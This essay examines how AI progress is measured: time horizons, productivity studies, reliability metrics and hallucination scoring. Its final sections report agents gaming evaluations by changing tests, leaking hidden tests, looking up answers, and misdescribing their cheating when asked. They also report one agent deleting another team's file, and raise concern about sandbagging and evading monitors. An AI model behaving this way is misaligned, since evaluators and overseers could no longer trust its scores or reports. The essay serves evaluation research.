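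The remaining objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible, so no agent could reach a high success rate. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, agents would have succeeded at about 58% of the feasible two-to-four-hour tasks in October and 44% of the feasible four-to-eight-hour ones. The implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 44, a large correction but far less than 33-fold.

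Naam also argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to score them, and METR agrees. His comparison is a strong reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but it is weaker evidence that progress is slow, because it uses the 80% horizon. In the table above, that horizon hardly moved while the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

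In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR has seen some of the company's internal evidence, but readers cannot see most of what the study relied on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main conclusion as capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

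METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check whether they agree with METR's interpretation or whether the evidence favours the low or high end of the range. They also can't test how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than other causes, such as more computing power. Public benchmark scores can help them check whether Anthropic's models are improving faster, but not why.

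### A company that doubled its pull requests

Outside the AI companies, the most detailed records concern programmers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, or proposed code changes that the company accepted. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

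Early adopters of AI were already unusually productive, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate its effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with their own earlier record:

log(pull requests by developer i in month t) = αᵢ + β₁ × Adopted + β₂ × Post + error.

Here αᵢ is the developer's usual level, Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI tools, and Post is 1 after the June announcement. Colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months show what would probably have happened anyway.

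Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, but it took roughly nine months to double. The company met its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the new pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers were not just splitting up their work. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

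The slow growth suggests that people need time to learn how to use AI, but better models could produce the same pattern. Three new Claude models came out during the period, and the researchers could not separate their effects because the records don't show which model a developer was using. The developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with unlimited access to commercial AI tools, they gained mostly on newer code and hardly at all on old projects.

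The number of pull requests doubled, but they no longer got all the checking they used to. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

### From more code to more software

Other companies have also found that review limits their gains. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry over to software output. With AI agents, reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

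In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains through to released software. They studied about 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026, when AI coding tools went from completing lines of code to carrying out whole tasks. For each generation of tools, the table shows the combined effect of that generation and the earlier ones. Most of the figures come from Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the study, and the 30% comes from MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*.

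| Tools adopted | Coding activity | Lines of code | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +40% | +228% | +10% |
| Also agents that work alongside the developer | +140% | +741% | +20% |
| Also agents that work on their own | +180% | – | +30% |

Of the workplace studies, this one comes closest to showing that people get more done with newer AI, because releases rose with each generation. But each generation combined better models with a different kind of tool, so the study doesn't show how much the models contributed. Developers also published more new apps from mid-2025, but Huxiu reports that total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of four app stores.

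Demirer and colleagues estimate that code and the human work that follows it have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one can hardly replace the other. A standard formula shows how tight this limit is:

output = (½ × code^ρ + ½ × human work^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. The equal weights are only for illustration. If the amount of code doubles and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

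Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, is much more optimistic about Anthropic. His central estimate is that its researchers' output has grown by a factor of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and their other work (σ) is 1, their output has grown by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

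The two calculations differ mainly in their assumptions about how people use the time AI saves. Kwa assumes that researchers spend it on whatever is holding them back, so output can keep growing even if code and other work are poor substitutes for each other. A programmer waiting for a colleague's review may not be able to do that. Anthropic's eightfold figure may also include padding. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 to get 4.4-fold, which lowers his estimate of the gain in research output to about twofold.

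Better models may also lead people to choose different work. Kwa describes colleagues at METR using AI to build things they would never have coded by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. If one of these things would have taken 25 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, the programmer has not saved 24 hours, because nobody would have built it by hand.

### A trial that would isolate the model

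To measure how much a better model helps people, researchers could randomly assign programmers to a 2023 model or a 2026 model. Everyone would do the same tasks with the same harness and training. Reviewers who didn't know which model a programmer had used would decide when the work was good enough, and the outcome would be the total time to reach that standard, including the reviewers' time. Because everyone would have some AI, fewer people might refuse to take part, though some might object to the older model.

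A single harness could still favour one model, since GPT-4 was not trained to work as an agent for hours. Testing both models in a 2023 harness and a 2026 harness would show how much of the gain comes from the model, how much comes from the harness, and how much appears only when the new model runs in the new harness.

The trial would not need to be very large if the difference between the models is large. METR's interval for its 47 new programmers extended about 12 points on either side of the estimate. A trial with that precision would detect a 16% reduction in time about four times out of five. Assigning a model to each programmer instead of each task would take more people, because programmers differ greatly in speed. But it would prevent programmers from saving their favourite tasks for the better model.

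OpenAI would have to supply the original GPT-4, which outsiders can no longer run. Researchers could substitute an open-weight model from 2023, such as Llama 2 70B, but it was weaker than GPT-4, so the trial would probably exaggerate the gain. METR has suggested short, intensive experiments with higher pay to reduce refusals. But a short trial would miss most of what people learn about using a model. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the full benefit of that learning took roughly nine months to appear.

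## Reliability, false statements and gaming of tests

Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how far people can rely on them. One may fail on the same few tasks every time while the other fails unpredictably, or say that it doesn't know an answer while the other invents one. One may also have earned part of its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. These properties don't always improve with the average score, and some have got worse from one model to the next.

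### Success on repeated runs

If a model succeeds on 90% of its runs, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. To raise that chance to 90%, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of runs, which would add less than 9 points to its benchmark score.

Runs of the same task are often not independent. The two invented models in the table both have an average success rate of 90%. Model A has a 90% chance of succeeding on every task, while model B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

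| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same task eight times, all successful | 43% | 90% |
| Same task eight times, at least one success | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight different tasks chosen at random, all successful | 43% | 43% |

Pass^k is the chance that a model succeeds in all k runs of a task, and pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. Suppose Model A succeeds in half its runs of every task, while Model B always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. Testers can't tell the two apart from one run of each task, because both would score about 50%. Model B is better for someone who repeats one job every day, because a single trial shows whether it can do the job. Model A is better for someone who can easily recognise a good answer and try again.

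### Reliability from 2024 to 2026

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured how these properties changed across 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

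Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. After each run they asked the agent how confident it was. They calculated 12 measures in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or the instructions have different wording.
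- **Predictability:** how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm that does.

The overall score averages the first three groups. Safety stays separate, because a rare but disastrous failure would hardly affect an average.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, much less than accuracy did. Newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained common. They were also noticeably better calibrated. A well-calibrated model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence.

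A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which answers to check. Models got better at separating their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

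The overall score probably understates what users gained. Only a ninth of it depends on whether repeated runs have the same outcome. Another ninth depends on whether the agent follows the same steps each time, which many users wouldn't care about. Two ninths depend on how well the agent handles tool failures and changed formats, and most models already scored close to the maximum on these.

The formula for consistent outcomes also gives no credit for ability. It is the average over all tasks of

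(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails a task five times out of five scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. If a newer model succeeds four times out of five where the old one always failed, its accuracy on that task rises by 80 points and its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

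The settings may also have put newer models at a disadvantage. The researchers turned off random sampling of tokens where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that option, so those models ran on their developers' default settings.

The study is still good evidence that accuracy can rise a long way without consistency rising as much. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but a company couldn't safely let it issue refunds unattended.

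### False statements and "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and declining to answer earns nothing. A guess with probability q of being right is then worth

q − w(1 − q)

on average, which is positive only if q is greater than w/(1 + w). With no penalty, every guess pays. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

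The makers of SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 test of short factual questions, proposed scoring of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set the penalty at 1. Their test, from Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The results include two measures besides accuracy:

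Omniscience Index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers).

The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one, instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer. The table shows four models from November 2025. Some of its figures were calculated from the published ones using these formulas.

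| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | About 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | About −10 |

GPT-5 ties for first place on accuracy and Haiku is far behind, but GPT-5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers. The choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer, GPT-5 would score about 14 and Haiku 5. They would tie at a penalty of about 0.83, and Haiku would score higher at any penalty above that.

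The hallucination rate is also misleading on its own. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 35 wrong, and declines the other 35. Its successor gets 60 right and 28 wrong, and declines 12. The hallucination rate rises from 50% to 70%, even though the newer model makes fewer false statements. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its index of zero would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested.

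Newer models did not always do better on the index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, beat Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which came out more than a year later and are stronger overall. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that the frontier models of 2025 found hard, so these error rates are much higher than users would see on everyday questions. A model with a search tool could also look up many of the answers, though it would first have to identify which questions needed a search.

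### The dispute over whether GPT-4 got worse

In mid-2023 many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this when it compared the model's March and June versions on several kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 became much better at it.

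Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked on the Princeton reliability study, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the study had tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes, using 500 numbers that were all prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On a test with only primes, the March version would therefore get almost full marks and the June version almost none, even if neither did any arithmetic.

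The fall in coding scores had a similar cause. The June version tended to add text around its programs, and the study counted an answer as a failure unless the whole answer ran as code. The study did not check whether the code itself was correct.

The 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study that includes composite numbers, and the reply doesn't fully explain them. If half the numbers were prime, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, which is close to the June score of 51% but far below the March score of 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor's test may have been harder, because they left out composites with factors below 30, which are the easiest to recognise.

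Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. This too could be a change in behaviour, which a different prompt might reverse. A lower score with one prompt can't show that the model has lost an ability, so testers would have to try several prompts. A company whose software relied on the old behaviour may suffer the same damage whether or not the model still has the ability.

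*GPT-Fathom* (2023), which tested OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, found a "seesaw phenomenon", in which a new version improves at some things and gets worse at others. It also found that the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant helps weaker models most and can reduce some abilities of stronger ones. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

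A comparison with "GPT-4" therefore needs to specify the version and cover more than one kind of task. Two versions three months apart differed by 33 points on the prime-number test, more than many later models gained over their predecessors on other benchmarks.

### How agents exploit a test

An agent that can run code or search the web may score well without doing the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguishes two forms of this. In what it calls solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the evaluation. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it can look up a newer version of the project on GitHub that already contains the bug fix. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task, for instance by changing the tests.

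NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, points out that such loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. It cites Scale AI, which found models searching for benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

In other cases the measured effect is tiny. CAISI found that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of its records for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and at least 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified. These are lower bounds, but if the true figures are close to them, this kind of cheating explains almost none of the rise in SWE-bench Verified scores since 2024.

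Cheating had a far larger effect when METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

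| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR has few very long tasks. Counting the runs in which Sol cheated as successes removes many of its failures on those tasks, while excluding the runs removes all the data for several of the most informative tasks.

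If cheating counts as failure, Sol's time horizon was no longer than the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The longest horizon had doubled more than four times in under five months if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

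Counting every cheating run as a failure can underrate a model, since it might have been able to do the task without the shortcut. Testers could check by closing the loophole and rerunning the task. A model may also underperform for other reasons, such as deliberately holding back, in which case its score is only a lower bound on its ability.

### Detecting cheating

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs cybersecurity tests in which agents must break into simulated systems within set limits. It used a language model to check the full record of each agent's actions for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on some runs. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the monitoring model can miss cases. AISI also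 has people review the records before it publishes results about what models can do.

Asking the models about their attempts to cheat is much less reliable. When AISI did this, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

Other evaluators also use language models as reviewers. CAISI has several reviewers rate their confidence that a run involved cheating from 1 to 10, and counts the runs that average at least 5. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this approach with hidden extra tests and a check for edited test files. The language model worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Unclear cases are harder for both human reviewers and models.

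*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that software can record whether an agent uses one, without relying on a reviewer's judgement. The software may miss loopholes that nobody planted. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic similarly made versions of common benchmarks that are impossible to solve honestly, so any success must come from cheating. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most of these tests, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating in its own tests, and thinks that training methods matter more.

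The widest comparison of recent models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

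The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs), but chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Some developers' newer models also cheated much less than their older ones. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

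Cheating rates show which models' results need the closest checking. A rate of 62.8% doesn't mean that 62.8% of a model's successes on other benchmarks are false, because many benchmarks offer few loopholes and an attempt to cheat can fail. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model might cheat less or might have become better at hiding it. METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour was in one way reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.
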